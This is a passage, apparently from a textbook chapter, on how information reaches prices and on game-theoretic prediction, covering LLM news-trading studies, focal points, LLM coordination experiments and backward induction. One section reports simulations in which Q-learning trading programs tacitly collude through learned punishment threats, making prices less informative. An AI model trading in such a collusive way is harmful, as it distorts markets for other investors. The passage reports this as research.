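The patterns weakened after publication but did not disappear. The remaining 0.264% a month is worth about 3% a year before trading costs, and McLean and Pontiff could reject both the hypothesis that publication had no effect and the hypothesis that it removed the patterns entirely. Returns after publication were higher for characteristics that mostly picked out shares that are expensive to trade or carry a lot of company-specific risk. This fits the idea that traders stop correcting prices when doing so costs more than it earns.

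The best-known pattern to persist after publication is momentum, the tendency of shares that have risen more than others over the past several months to keep doing better. Narasimhan Jegadeesh and Sheridan Titman reported it in 1993, and in 2001 they found that the returns had increased since their original paper. In 2003, William Schwert found the opposite for two other famous patterns, the high returns on small companies and on companies whose shares are cheap relative to their assets. He found that index funds built on these patterns had earned nothing extra since the patterns were published.

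Momentum has continued even though the pattern is public knowledge, but that doesn't settle whether its returns are a reward for risk or a pricing error that is expensive to correct. Out of 97 patterns, a few would do well after publication by luck, so the average across all of them is better evidence of whether patterns survive publication than any single case.

### Language models that read the news

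If the cost of information determines how much of it prices reflect, a cheap program that understands the news should make prices reflect more. *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?* (Lopez-Lira and Tang, 2023) tested OpenAI's language model GPT-4 on headlines about 4,123 American companies from October 2021 to May 2024. The model judged whether each headline was good, bad or neutral for the company's share price. Its training text ended in September 2021, so it could not have memorized the price changes that followed.

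For overnight headlines, GPT-4's ratings correctly predicted the direction of the market's first reaction on 93% of days. Nobody could profit from that, because prices moved before anyone could trade. But prices then tended to drift further in the same direction for a day or two. Buying shares with good news and selling short those with bad news earned an average of 0.34% a day before trading costs. Replacing the holdings every day makes those costs high, and Lopez-Lira and Tang say only traders with very low costs, such as market makers, could exploit the drift.

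The drift was strongest for small companies and after bad news. There was little drift after earnings reports and clinical trial results, as in the drug company example, and more after news that insiders had traded their own company's shares, perhaps because traders find that news harder to interpret.

Profits from this strategy fell over the period. Lopez-Lira and Tang measured them with the Sharpe ratio, the average return above that of a safe investment, divided by the standard deviation of the return. The annualized ratio was 6.54 in the last quarter of 2021, 3.68 in 2022, 2.33 in 2023 and 1.22 in the first five months of 2024. If yearly returns followed a bell curve, a strategy with a ratio of 1.22 would lose money in about one year in nine, and one with a ratio of 3.68 almost never would.

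They call this suggestive evidence that the spread of language models is removing the pattern. But the ratio had already dropped sharply before OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, so the early part of the fall must have another explanation. The 2021 figure also comes from a single quarter. The decline in 2023 and 2024 fits their account better, but many other things changed in those years, and the data end before much more capable models became available. In their theoretical model, as in Grossman and Stiglitz's, some predictability remains even after many traders have adopted the technology.

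The drift strategy did much better with GPT-4 than with smaller models. Its Sharpe ratio over the whole period was 2.97 with GPT-4 and 1.66 with its predecessor GPT-3.5, and it lost money with most of the basic models. A better forecaster finds more predictable price changes, but if many traders use the same one, their trading will remove those changes.

### Learning algorithms that trade less than they should

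That argument assumes that traders compete. Suppose two trading programs learn on Sunday that the trial results are good, so the drug company's shares, now priced at 50, will be worth 80. Each block of shares they buy raises the price by 1.

| Blocks each program buys | Price | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 and 10 | 70 | 100 each |
| 7.5 and 7.5 | 65 | 112.5 each |
| 11.25 and 7.5 | 68.75 | 126.6 and 84.4 |

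Buying 10 each is the Nash equilibrium. Both do better if they buy only 7.5 each, as a cartel would, but each is then tempted to buy 11.25 and profit at the other's expense. Buying less also leaves the price further from 80, so everyone else learns less from it.

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) tested whether learning programs would limit their trading without being told to in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*. In their simulated market, two programs are given each asset's value, other traders buy and sell at random or largely ignore news, and a market maker sets the price from the total orders. The programs use Q-learning, a simple form of trial and error. Each keeps a table of estimated values for every order size in every situation. It usually places the order with the highest estimate, sometimes tries a random one (less often over time), and adjusts the estimates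 according to its profits. The programs can't communicate, and each maximises only its own profit.

Each of the 1,000 sessions lasted until neither program had changed its strategy for a million rounds. On a scale where 0 is competition and 1 is a perfect cartel, the programs averaged about 0.75 when there was little random trading and many investors ignored the news. Their profits were about 10% higher than under competition, close to the 9.4% in the example above (three quarters of the way from 100 to 112.5 is 109.4).

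In this setting the programs had learned something like a threat. They traded cautiously after moderate price movements. After a large movement, which usually meant that someone had traded aggressively, both traded aggressively for about two rounds before becoming cautious again. In a test that added unexpected orders to the market, tiny orders had no effect, while larger ones of different sizes all set off a similar burst of aggressive trading. The cartel behaviour disappeared when the previous price was removed from the programs' inputs.

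The programs also held back in very noisy markets, where the price is no use for detecting cheating. They did so because of a flaw in how they learn. A large order that coincides with unlucky random trading loses a lot of money, so the program gives it a low estimated value and rarely tries it again, which leaves the error uncorrected. The program also overrates large orders that get lucky, but it repeats those until the estimate falls. It therefore ends up underrating large orders. Dou and colleagues call this "artificial stupidity", and the threat "artificial intelligence". Both mechanisms left prices less informative and further from the assets' true values.

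Aaron Brown (2025) objects to the word "collusion" in a Bloomberg column, *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*. He points out that colluding means having a secret agreement, while the researchers say there was no agreement, communication or intent. The objection matters in law, since American competition enforcement looks for evidence of communication or shared intent, but it doesn't affect the finding about prices.

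The result may not carry over to real markets. The working paper contains only simulations, which took between about 20 million and 50 billion rounds to settle. This long training is less unrealistic than it sounds, because trading firms often train such programs in simulated markets before using them. But real firms use different programs and change them often, and new competitors can enter. In the simulations, increasing the number of informed programs reduced the collusion.

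### Predictable traders, unpredictable prices

Once the programs in these simulations settle, they stop experimenting, and each always places the same order in the same situation. Someone with a copy of a program's table could predict its strategy perfectly, but couldn't predict whether its next order would be to buy or to sell without knowing the next asset's value, which is random.

The drug company's price is unpredictable for the same reason. None of the traders chooses at random, as a player of matching pennies should. If they care only about the average payment, anyone can predict that after good results they will buy when the price is below 80 and sell when it is above 80. This predictable trading keeps the price at 80, and the unpredictable change comes from the regulator's decision.

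Even an exact forecast of a trade can be worthless. An index fund, which copies a published list of shares, has to buy shares in any company that joins the list, usually on a date announced in advance. If other traders expect the purchase to raise the price, they buy as soon as they hear the announcement, so the price rises then. By the time the fund buys, traders can no longer profit from knowing which shares it will buy and when.

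## Games with more than one equilibrium

The drug company's share has one price at which nobody wants to buy or sell more, so traders who have never met all push it to that price. Ana and Ben, driving home from the stadium, have two ways to stay off each other's road, and each works only if both drivers expect it. Which equilibrium the players expect doesn't matter in two-player zero-sum games, because all the equilibria have the same value, but it does matter in most other games.

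### What rationality alone rules out

In 1984 the economists Douglas Bernheim and David Pearce, working separately, asked what a forecaster can deduce if all he knows is that the players are rational and that this is common knowledge. Their answer was the set of rationalizable strategies. A strategy is rationalizable if it is a best response to some belief about the other players, and that belief gives weight only to strategies that the others could justify in the same way. To find them, start with every strategy and keep deleting those that are not a best response to anything still on the list:

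$$R_i^{0} = S_i, \qquad R_i^{n+1} = \{s_i \in R_i^n : s_i \text{ is a best response to some belief over } R_{-i}^n\}$$

Here $S_i$ contains all of player $i$'s strategies, $R_i^n$ contains those that survive $n$ rounds, and $R_{-i}^n$ contains the other players' survivors.

Sometimes this gives an exact forecast. Suppose two firms sell the same spring water, which costs them nothing, at a price of 120 minus the total amount they sell. If one firm sells $q$, the other's best response is to sell $60 - q/2$. So neither firm will sell more than 60, which means neither should sell less than 30. Then neither should sell more than 45, or less than 37.5, and the range keeps narrowing until only 40 is left.

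With a third firm, the method stops after one round of deletions. Each firm's best response is now 60 minus half of what the other two sell together. The other two might sell up to 120 between them, so any amount from 0 to 60 is a best response to some amount they could sell. The only Nash equilibrium is for each firm to sell 30, but a forecaster who assumes only rationality can't rule out one firm selling nothing while another sells 60.

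The method deletes none of Ana's or Ben's options. Both might even take the bridge because each wrongly expects the other to take the tunnel, though neither has reasoned badly.

### The stag hunt

Knowing that players will reach an equilibrium narrows the forecast, but more than one outcome may still be possible. In a game based on a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau, two hunters each decide whether to hunt a stag or a hare. They can catch a stag only together.

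| | Other hunts stag | Other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| You hunt stag | 10 | 0 |
| You hunt hare | 7 | 7 |

Both hunting stag is an equilibrium, because a hunter who switched would get 7 instead of 10. Both hunting hare is also an equilibrium, because a hunter who switched would get nothing. (In a third, each hunts stag with probability 0.7.)

John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten compared such equilibria in two ways in their 1988 book on equilibrium selection. One equilibrium payoff-dominates another if every player does better in it, so stag payoff-dominates hare, with 10 each against 7. Risk dominance compares how much each player would lose if they alone left each equilibrium. A hunter loses 3 by leaving the stag equilibrium and 7 by leaving the hare equilibrium. The equilibrium with the larger product of the two hunters' losses risk-dominates, which is hare, with $7 \times 7 = 49$ against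 $3 \times 3 = 9$ for stag. In a symmetric game like this, the risk-dominant action is the best response to a partner who is equally likely to do either. Against such a partner, hunting stag yields 5 on average and hunting hare yields 7.

Harsanyi and Selten gave payoff dominance priority, arguing that rational players would see that they both prefer the payoff-dominant equilibrium. Harsanyi later relied on risk dominance instead. A hunter who prefers the stag still shouldn't hunt it unless he is at least 70% sure that his partner will, and the same is true for his partner.

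### How slight uncertainty can select an equilibrium

Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme gave another argument for risk dominance in 1993. They analyzed what they called a global game, in which players don't know the payoffs exactly and each makes a slightly different estimate.

Suppose a hare is worth some amount $x$. Each hunter privately estimates $x$ with a small error, say up to 0.1 either way, and $x$ could be anything from below 0 to above 10. If $x$ were common knowledge and lay between 0 and 10, both equilibria would exist. With private estimates, only one survives:

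1. A hunter whose estimate is well above 10 hunts hare whatever his partner does.
2. Now consider a hunter whose estimate is exactly 10. His partner's estimate is as likely to be above 10 as below it, so the partner hunts hare with a probability of at least a half. Stag is therefore worth at most 5 to him and hare about 10, so he hunts hare too.
3. The same reasoning then applies to someone whose estimate is 9.9, then 9.8, and so on. It stops at 5, where hare is no longer worth more than an even chance of 10.
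4. Starting from estimates below 0, where everyone hunts stag, the reasoning works upwards and also stops at 5.

So each hunter hunts stag if his estimate is below 5 and hare if it is above 5. When a hare is actually worth 7, both hunt hare, however small the errors in their estimates. Both hunting hare is the risk-dominant equilibrium, and Carlsson and van Damme proved that small errors lead players to the risk-dominant equilibrium in two-player games with two actions generally.

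This result, which reduces two possible outcomes to one, depends on the kind of uncertainty. Jonathan Weinstein and Muhamet Yildiz showed in 2007 that, under broad conditions, any rationalizable strategy can become the only one left after some equally small change in what the players believe about the payoffs and each other. To predict what the hunters will do, a forecaster would therefore have to know exactly what kind of small doubt they have. Experiments also give the theory only partial support. *An Experimental Study of Uncertainty in Coordination Games* reports that uncertainty about the number of players affected people's choices more than private uncertainty about economic conditions did, and that choices under private uncertainty were further from the theory's predictions.

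### Why repetition widens the range

In theory, playing a game repeatedly makes it harder for players to settle on one outcome, because they can make their actions depend on what happened in earlier rounds.

Take a prisoner's dilemma in which both players get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Played once, it has a single equilibrium, in which both defect. Now suppose Ana and Ben play it without end and each cooperates until someone defects, then defects forever. If Ana defects, she gets 5 today and 1 in every later round, instead of 3 in every round. With a discount rate of $\gamma$, cooperating is at least as good when

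$$\frac{3}{1-\gamma} \ge 5 + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}, \quad \text{so} \quad \gamma \ge \tfrac12$$

Cooperation is therefore an equilibrium for reasonably patient players, and so is defecting forever. The same threat can also support unequal arrangements. Ben could defect in every second round while Ana cooperates throughout, which gives him 4 per round on average and her 1.5. If she ever defects, both then defect forever and she gets 1 per round, so a patient Ana keeps cooperating.

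The folk theorem, so called because game theorists knew it well before anyone published it, makes this general. Let a player's minmax payoff be the least that the others can hold that player to:

$$\underline{v}_i = \min_{\sigma_{-i}} \max_{\sigma_i} u_i(\sigma_i, \sigma_{-i})$$

In the prisoner's dilemma, each player's minmax payoff is 1, since defecting always earns at least that much. For any average payoffs that the players could produce together and that give everyone more than their minmax payoff, some equilibrium of the endlessly repeated game yields those payoffs if the players are patient enough. A forecaster who knows that Ana and Ben are rational and very patient can therefore predict little more than that neither will average less than 1.

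### Focal points

Real people coordinate better than the theory suggests. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling reported asking people in New Haven, Connecticut, to imagine having to meet a stranger in New York on a given day, without having agreed on a time or place. A majority chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Schelling called such an answer a focal point, an option that players converge on without communicating because it stands out to all of them.

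The payoffs can't explain the choice, because any place would do as long as both people chose it. A theory based only on payoffs must treat identical options alike, so with 100 possible meeting places it predicts that two people have a 1% chance of meeting. Grand Central stood out because the players shared a connection to New Haven, and trains from New Haven arrive there. People from elsewhere might well have named a different landmark with the same payoffs.

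Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994), in *The Nature of Salience*, measured the effect by giving students open questions such as "name a flower". One group simply answered, while the other earned money for giving the same answer as an unknown partner. "Rose" was chosen by 35% of the first group and 67% of the second. When asked for a year, 8% of the first group gave its most common answer, while 61% of the second group wrote 1990. When asked for a positive number, the most common answer was 7 in the first group (11%) and 1 in the second (40%).

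Many of the students dropped the answer they liked for one that they thought others would find obvious. This made them easier to predict, but only for a forecaster who knew what students in Britain around 1990 would find obvious. A fellow student might predict their answers better than a much stronger mathematician from another culture.

### A dollar's difference

Focal points work less well when the players' interests differ even slightly. In *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008) asked people in Chicago to imagine that they and a University of Chicago student each had to name one of two skyscrapers, the Sears Tower or the less famous AT&T Building. Each would get \$100 if their answers matched. About 90% chose the Sears Tower, so two players picked at random would match 82% of the time.

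In a second version, one player would get \$101 and the other \$100 if both chose the Sears Tower, with the amounts reversed for the AT&T Building. Only about 60% of players now chose the Sears Tower, which gives a pair a 52% chance of matching, barely better than tossing coins. It makes no sense to risk \$100 for one extra dollar, but the difference was enough to make players wonder which building the other would choose.

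The money in that game was imaginary, but a version with real payments and two options called X and Y gave a similar result. When both options paid each player \$5, players matched 64% of the time. When each option paid one of them ten cents more, they matched 38% of the time, worse than chance. Most players chose the option that favoured their partner, so pairs often failed to match. When the difference was \$1 or \$5, most chose the option that favoured themselves and matched a little less than half the time.

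### Groups that settle for less

Even when everyone prefers the same equilibrium, a group may not reach it. Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, had seven groups of 14 to 16 people play a larger version of the stag hunt. Each person chose a whole number from 1 to 7, which can be thought of as how hard to work. Everyone's pay depended on the lowest number in the group:

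$$\text{pay} = \$0.60 + \$0.20 \times \text{lowest number} - \$0.10 \times \text{own number}$$

Each player earns \$1.30 if everyone chooses 7 and \$0.70 if everyone chooses 1. Any number is an equilibrium if everyone chooses it, because each step higher costs a player ten cents and gains nothing, while each step lower saves ten cents but loses twenty.

In the first round about a third of the players chose 7, but no group's lowest number was above 4. By the fourth round the lowest number in every group was 1. In the tenth round, 72% of the players chose 1.

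Suppose you think that each of 14 other players is 95% likely to choose 7 and will otherwise choose 1. The chance that all of them choose 7 is $0.95^{14}$, or 49%, so choosing 7 earns you \$0.685 on average, slightly less than the \$0.70 you would get for certain by choosing 1. With only one partner and the same 95%, choosing 7 earns \$1.24 on average. In the experiment, nearly all pairs who played together repeatedly reached 7.

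A forecaster who expected rational people to reach the equilibrium they all preferred would have been wrong about every large group, because these groups eventually settled on the safe option. Predicting the safe option from the start would have been badly wrong about the first round.

History can also determine the outcome. In *Strategic Uncertainty, Equilibrium Selection, and Coordination Failure in Average Opinion Games* (1991), the same researchers based pay on the group's middle choice instead of the lowest. Groups tended to stay at the middle choice from the first round, so someone who saw that round could predict the last one without any theory of rationality. In a 1993 paper, they auctioned the right to play a game of this kind, and the players then reached the best equilibrium. The bidding may have worked as a signal, because a person who pays more for a place than the poor equilibria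 would return must expect a good one, and everyone could see the price.

### Why focal points work

Economists have two main explanations for how people find a focal point. In the first, people reason about each other in a limited number of steps. Someone who expects their partner to pick a personal favourite chooses the option most people favour. Someone who thinks one step further expects their partner to reason this way, and chooses the same option.

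The rival explanation is team reasoning. A player asks "what should we do?" rather than "what will my partner do, and what should I do about it?", then looks for the rule that would work best if both followed it, and follows it. The best rule may not involve anybody's favourite. Suppose the options are Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario. Florida might be many people's favourite, but Ontario is the only one in Canada, so "choose the odd one out" would work well for a team.

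Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues (2010), in *Explaining Focal Points*, tested the two accounts on about 50 people each in Amsterdam and Nottingham. They asked participants to pick an option, guess what another person would choose, or coordinate with a partner. If people reason in steps, their answers when coordinating should resemble their guesses, since both start from what the other person would pick. If they reason as a team, coordinating can produce different and better-matched answers.

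The table shows how much more often two random participants gave the same answer than they would have by choosing at random. A score of 1 means they did no better than chance.

| Instruction | Amsterdam | Nottingham |
|---|---|---|
| Pick | 1.12 | 1.20 |
| Guess | 1.27 | 1.98 |
| Coordinate | 1.85 | 2.18 |

In Amsterdam, people matched much more often when they were coordinating than when they were guessing, and they shifted toward the one option that lacked a feature the others shared, which fits team reasoning. In Nottingham, people matched nearly as often when guessing as when coordinating, and on the question about the states they chose Florida under both instructions, which fits reasoning in steps. The researchers concluded that people reason differently in different contexts. That is plausible, but a forecaster must still work out which kind of reasoning a new question will provoke.

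Theorists also disagree about whether choosing a focal point is rational at all. Noticing that Grand Central stands out gives me a reason to go there only if I expect you to go, and you have a reason to go only if you expect me to. *Salience and focusing in pure coordination games* (Colman, 1997) offers only a conditional justification for choosing focal points. Team reasoning avoids the circularity, but it changes what it means to choose rationally.

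### Language models and focal points

Language models learn from human writing, so they might have picked up what people find obvious. Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, gave the Amsterdam and Nottingham questions to more than 20 models and told each one it was paired with another language model. They shuffled the options and asked each question 90 times.

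Pooled models from Meta, Alibaba and OpenAI did roughly as well as people in Amsterdam but clearly worse in Nottingham. Models from the same family matched each other more often. Meta's large Llama models scored 2.24 in Amsterdam and 2.50 in Nottingham when told to coordinate, and Alibaba's Qwen models scored 1.92 and 2.14. People scored 1.85 and 2.18, so models paired within one company can do about as well as people paired within one city.

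The options that stood out to the models often differed from those that stood out to people. Asked to choose between winning champagne, chocolate, money, a trophy or nothing, people overwhelmingly chose money, and two of them would match 87% of the time. The models most often chose chocolate and matched 54% of the time. Given the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000, people usually picked 2000 when guessing, while many models picked 1979 because it is the only prime number. On the question about states, the models tended to choose the first option listed, which doesn't help them match if the partner sees the list in a different order.

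These habits also make it harder for models to coordinate with people. When Aharon and colleagues mixed answers from OpenAI's GPT-oss-120B with human answers, the Nottingham coordination score was 0.87 lower than for people alone. Instructions could partly fix this. Models told that they and their partner were both from Nottingham almost always chose Saturday night, the popular human answer, when asked about times of the week.

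Extra reasoning didn't help. GPT-oss can be set to low, medium or high reasoning, and the higher settings sometimes made coordination worse. The model would write an elaborate argument and then choose the first item on the list. At the highest setting it sometimes chose 1978 because Nottingham Forest won the football league that year, which is a poor reason to expect a partner to choose it.

Model size made more difference in a bargaining game in which two players each choose who should get each disc on a board. If they agree on a disc, the chosen player receives its value, and if they disagree, both lose a fifth of it. The models played with the recorded choices of students. The GPT-oss model with 120 billion parameters earned 28.5 points on average, about as much as the one with 20 billion. But its human partners earned 32.0 points, while the smaller model's partners earned 18.8, because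 the larger model and its partners disagreed about fewer discs.

### Copies of the same model

Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, told each of 13 models that it was playing against a copy of itself. The copies played each game once and couldn't communicate. The researchers rotated the labels so that a habit of choosing the first option wouldn't look like coordination. They scored results from −1 for the worst joint outcome to 1 for the best, with 0 for the worst equilibrium in which both players use the same strategy.

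A score of 0 corresponds to a poor equilibrium, so a positive score doesn't always mean that players did better than equilibrium theory allows. In a stag hunt, two copies that both hunt the stag get a positive score by playing the better equilibrium. A positive score is more surprising in a prisoner's dilemma, since it requires at least one player to cooperate. A copy might cooperate because it reasons that the other copy will reach the same conclusion, so it is choosing between both cooperating and both defecting.

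Copies did well when they needed to match, with most models scoring above 0 in stag hunts and other games in which both players gain by choosing alike. When they needed to differ, as Ana and Ben do, several models scored below −0.5. If two copies read the same instructions and think in the same way, both take the bridge, even though this similarity would let one copy predict the other perfectly.

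The strongest models largely avoided this problem. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash reached the best joint outcome in five of the seven kinds of game, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna came close to it in four. It isn't clear how the copies took different roles. The researchers ran them as Player 1 and Player 2, so a model might use its number to decide who takes the bridge, but the researchers also write that the copies had nothing to break the tie.

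Among the 11 smaller models (1 to 14 billion parameters), size did not predict success. The researchers warn that they can't separate the two strongest models' ability from differences in how their companies run them. They tested only the smaller models in teams of two or three, where a player has to anticipate several others at once. A few models still beat the baseline in most games with two actions, but nearly every score fell below it in games with three.

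More capable models can leave a group worse off when they compete for limited resources, according to *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026). Models do better when they can watch each other and adjust. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test by Agashe and colleagues in which language models without special training matched or beat programs trained for Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen. A cook who sees a partner walk to the stove can chop the onions, but Ana and Ben have to choose their roads before either can see where the other has gone.

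## Backward induction and common knowledge of rationality

When players take turns and can see every earlier move, each only has to predict what the other will do next. Backward induction does this by working out the last move first and reasoning back to the first. Kalmár's way of sorting chess positions, which starts from the checkmates, works the same way. If no player gets the same payoff from two endings, backward induction produces exactly one line of play, so a forecaster who trusts it doesn't have to choose among several equilibria. In some games, though, hardly anyone plays the way it predicts.

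### The centipede game

The game theorist Robert Rosenthal devised the best-known example around 1981. In the version below, Ana and Ben take turns choosing whether to stop the game or pass. The payoffs are in dollars.

| Turn | Who decides | Ana gets if the game stops here | Ben gets if the game stops here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | Ben | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | Ana | 16 | 4 |
| 4 | Ben | 8 | 32 |
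| 5 | Ana | 64 | 16 |
| 6 | Ben | 32 | 128 |
| Nobody stops | | 256 | 64 |

At turn 6, Ben gets \$128 by stopping and \$64 by passing, so he stops. Ana can foresee this at turn 5. If she passes she will get \$32, so she stops and takes \$64. Ben can foresee that at turn 4, so he stops too. The same reasoning applies at every earlier turn, so Ana stops at turn 1 and takes \$4, leaving Ben with \$1. Both would have been better off if the game had ended at turn 3 or later. Ana stops at turn 1 in every Nash equilibrium of this game.

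### What Ben should think if Ana passes

Ana stops because of what she thinks Ben would do at turn 2. But if the theory is right, the game never reaches turn 2, so to predict his choice there she has to imagine him having seen her make a move that the theory rules out.

Pacuit and Roy (2012), in *Epistemic Game Theory*, consider what Ana's opponent could conclude from her move. Perhaps she made a mistake, or perhaps she doubts that he is rational or that he thinks she is. In either case, their rationality is no longer common knowledge, and the argument that he should stop at turn 2 relied on it.

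It doesn't take much doubt to change his choice. Stopping at turn 2 gives Ben \$8. If he passes, he gets \$4 if Ana stops at turn 3, and \$32 if she passes again and he then stops. Passing is better if the probability $p$ that she passes again satisfies

$$32p + 4(1-p) > 8, \quad \text{so} \quad p > \tfrac17$$

By the same calculation, Ana should pass at turn 1 if she thinks there is more than a one in seven chance that Ben will. So she has a good reason to pass if doing so would make Ben think she might pass again. The economist Philip Reny made a similar objection in 1992. He argued that even if everyone believes at the start that everyone maximises expected utility, a pass at turn 1 would end this shared belief, so later play need not follow backward induction and passing can be rational.

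### Aumann's theorem

The mathematician Robert Aumann took the opposite side in *Backward induction and common knowledge of rationality* (1995), proving that if the players' rationality is common knowledge in a game of this kind, they follow the backward induction path.

The result depends on an exact definition of rationality. Let $s$ be the strategies that the players have actually adopted, including what each would do at turns that never come. Let $h_i^v(s)$ be what player $i$ would earn if play started at position $v$ and followed $s$, and let $K_i$ mean "player $i$ knows that". Player $i$ is rational at $v$ if, for every other strategy $t_i$,

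$$\text{not } K_i\big[\,h_i^v(s \text{ with } t_i \text{ in place of } s_i) > h_i^v(s)\,\big]$$

Aumann's theorem requires that at each of a player's positions, even those the player knows nobody will reach, the player doesn't know of any other plan that would earn more from that position on. Aumann called this substantive rationality.

In the centipede game, the proof starts at turn 6, where Ben earns more by stopping than by passing. If he is rational there, he plans to stop. Ana knows that he is rational at turn 6, so she knows his plan, and if she is rational at turn 5, she plans to stop there. Ben knows all of this, so he plans to stop at turn 4. Each step back requires one more layer of knowledge about knowledge, and common knowledge provides all the layers required. *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information* (2022) sets out the same induction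 for any game tree.

Throughout the proof, "knows" means what the players know before the game begins. So Ben's plan for turn 2 has to be sensible given what he knew about Ana at the start, not given what he would think after watching her pass.

### Rational at a position that nobody reaches

The philosopher Robert Stalnaker showed how much this matters with an example, which Pacuit and Roy work through. Ana moves first, then Ben, then Ana again. This time their interests are identical:

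- If Ana stops at turn 1, each gets 2.
- If Ben stops at turn 2, each gets 1.
- If Ana stops at turn 3, each gets 0.
- If nobody stops, each gets 3.

Backward induction predicts that both will pass every time and get 3. Now suppose Ana stops at turn 1 but would pass at turn 3 if play got that far, and Ben would stop at turn 2. Ana's choice is rational, because she knows that passing would give her 1 instead of 2. Ben's plan is rational too. He knows that Ana will stop at turn 1 and that she would pass at turn 3. But if she passed at turn 1, she would have done something he was certain she wouldn't do. He would then think it possible that she would stop at turn 3, which would leave him with 0, so he would stop and take 1.

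Under Aumann's definition, Ben is not rational at turn 2, because he knows at the start that Ana would pass at turn 3, so passing would earn him 3. Under Stalnaker's definition, he is rational, because his choice is judged by what he would believe if turn 2 were reached. Both players are then rational at every turn, and this is common knowledge, but they still do not reach the outcome that backward induction predicts.

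In *Substantive Rationality and Backward Induction*, Halpern describes a 1998 round table at which Aumann stated his theorem and Stalnaker then stated what looked like its negation, apparently using the same definitions. Halpern found that both were correct. They differ on how a player may revise his beliefs after an unexpected move. If he may expect only continuations that he already thought possible before the game, common knowledge of rationality does lead to the backward-induction outcome. Stalnaker's Ben breaks this rule, because before the game he was sure that Ana would pass at turn 3.

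Rationality alone does not determine whether people should follow this rule. If Ana's finger slipped, Ben has no reason to change his expectations about her next move, but if she passed on purpose, he may have good reason to. Binmore, whose 1987 paper started much of this debate, holds that rational players would not necessarily keep to backward induction after someone had departed from it, and he thought that most of the field had come to agree. De Vito (2021) models the difference between a slip and an intentional move by separating what a player plans from what the player does. Backward induction follows if everyone plans optimally and believes, whatever has happened so far, that the others will carry out their plans from now on, and if all of this is common belief.

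Another proposal is that players keep believing the others are rational for as long as the evidence allows. According to Pacuit and Roy, the dominant view in 2012 was that rationality together with this persistent shared belief leads to the backward-induction result. Several sets of assumptions would therefore justify the forecast, but all of them depend on how players interpret surprises, which a forecaster can't infer just from knowing that the players are rational.

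In *On the Centipede Game*, Aumann (1998) also avoids the problem for that game by assuming only that players choose rationally at the turns that are actually reached, given what they know when they choose. Suppose this is common knowledge, and the latest turn at which the game could end is turn 5. Then Ben knows at turn 4 that if he passes, Ana will stop at turn 5 and he will get \$16 instead of the \$32 he would get by stopping. Passing would therefore be irrational at a turn that was reached, which contradicts the assumption. The same argument rules out every turn but the first as the latest possible ending. The argument doesn't depend on what anyone would do after an impossible move, because it uses only the choice made one turn before the latest possible ending.

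This answers the worry about imaginary positions, but the assumption it needs is stronger than it looks. It has to be common knowledge, with no doubt, that nobody will ever choose irrationally. In the game above, a one in seven chance of a pass is already too high. Aumann also notes that this weaker kind of rationality is not enough in other games.

### Cooperating until near the end

The same reasoning applies to a prisoner's dilemma that both players know will end. Suppose Ana and Ben will play exactly 1,000 rounds with the payoffs used earlier: 3 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 5 for the defector and 0 for the cooperator if only one defects. Both defect in round 1,000 because no round follows it. Their choices in round 999 therefore can't affect what happens next, so they defect in that round too, and so on back to round 1. They get 1,000 points each instead of the 3,000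 they would get by always cooperating. This reasoning doesn't apply to the endless version because it has no last round to start from.

Philip Pettit and Robert Sugden objected that this argument requires the players to believe they will still be rational in later rounds, and that they aren't entitled to that belief. *Decision-making and the backward induction argument* (1999) replies that a weaker assumption is enough, namely that the players don't believe they will be *irrational* later. That seems a fair reply before play begins, but it is less convincing if the players have already cooperated for twenty rounds, which the argument says can't happen.

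In 1982 David Kreps, Paul Milgrom, John Roberts and Robert Wilson showed that a slight doubt about the other player can keep cooperation going for most of a long game. In a simplified version of their argument, Ben thinks there is a 1% chance that Ana is a grim player, who cooperates until he defects and then defects forever, regardless of her own score. Otherwise she is an ordinary player who wants as many points as possible. Nobody has defected so far and $N$ rounds remain.

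If Ben defects now, he gets at most 5 in this round. After that Ana defects whichever kind she is, since an ordinary Ana has no more reason to cooperate. So Ben's total is at most $5 + (N-1) = N+4$.

If he instead cooperates until she defects, he gets at least $3N$ against a grim player. Against an ordinary one the worst case is that she defects immediately, which gives him 0 now and 1 in each later round, or $N-1$ in total. On average he gets at least

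$$0.01 \times 3N + 0.99\,(N-1) = 1.02N - 0.99$$

This is more than $N+4$ whenever at least 250 rounds remain, so Ben cooperates until then.

An ordinary Ana can work this out. If she defects early, she reveals that she isn't grim, and they both defect for the rest of the game. She does better by acting like a grim player as long as Ben is going to cooperate. So both cooperate for at least the first 750 rounds, even if Ana is ordinary and Ben is 99% sure of it. In a game of a million rounds, they would cooperate in all but about the last 250. If the chance of a grim player were 10% instead of 1%, they would cooperate in all but about the last 25.

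These bounds are cautious, and cooperation could last longer. A forecaster who assumes perfect common knowledge of rationality predicts 1,000 rounds of defection, but allowing for a 1% doubt changes the prediction to at least 750 rounds of cooperation.

A language model can be something like a grim player. Elif Akata and colleagues (2025) had language models play ten-round games and found that OpenAI's GPT-4 was particularly unforgiving in the prisoner's dilemma, where it defected for the rest of the game after its partner had defected once.

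### What people do in the centipede game

Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey ran the first well-known experiment on the centipede game in 1992, with students. The first player stopped at once in only 37 of 662 games (about 6%). In 23 games nobody stopped, although the last player would have earned more by stopping. McKelvey and Palfrey explained the results with a model much like the one for the prisoner's dilemma, in which players suspect that a few of the others will always pass. Their model also assumes that players sometimes make mistakes.

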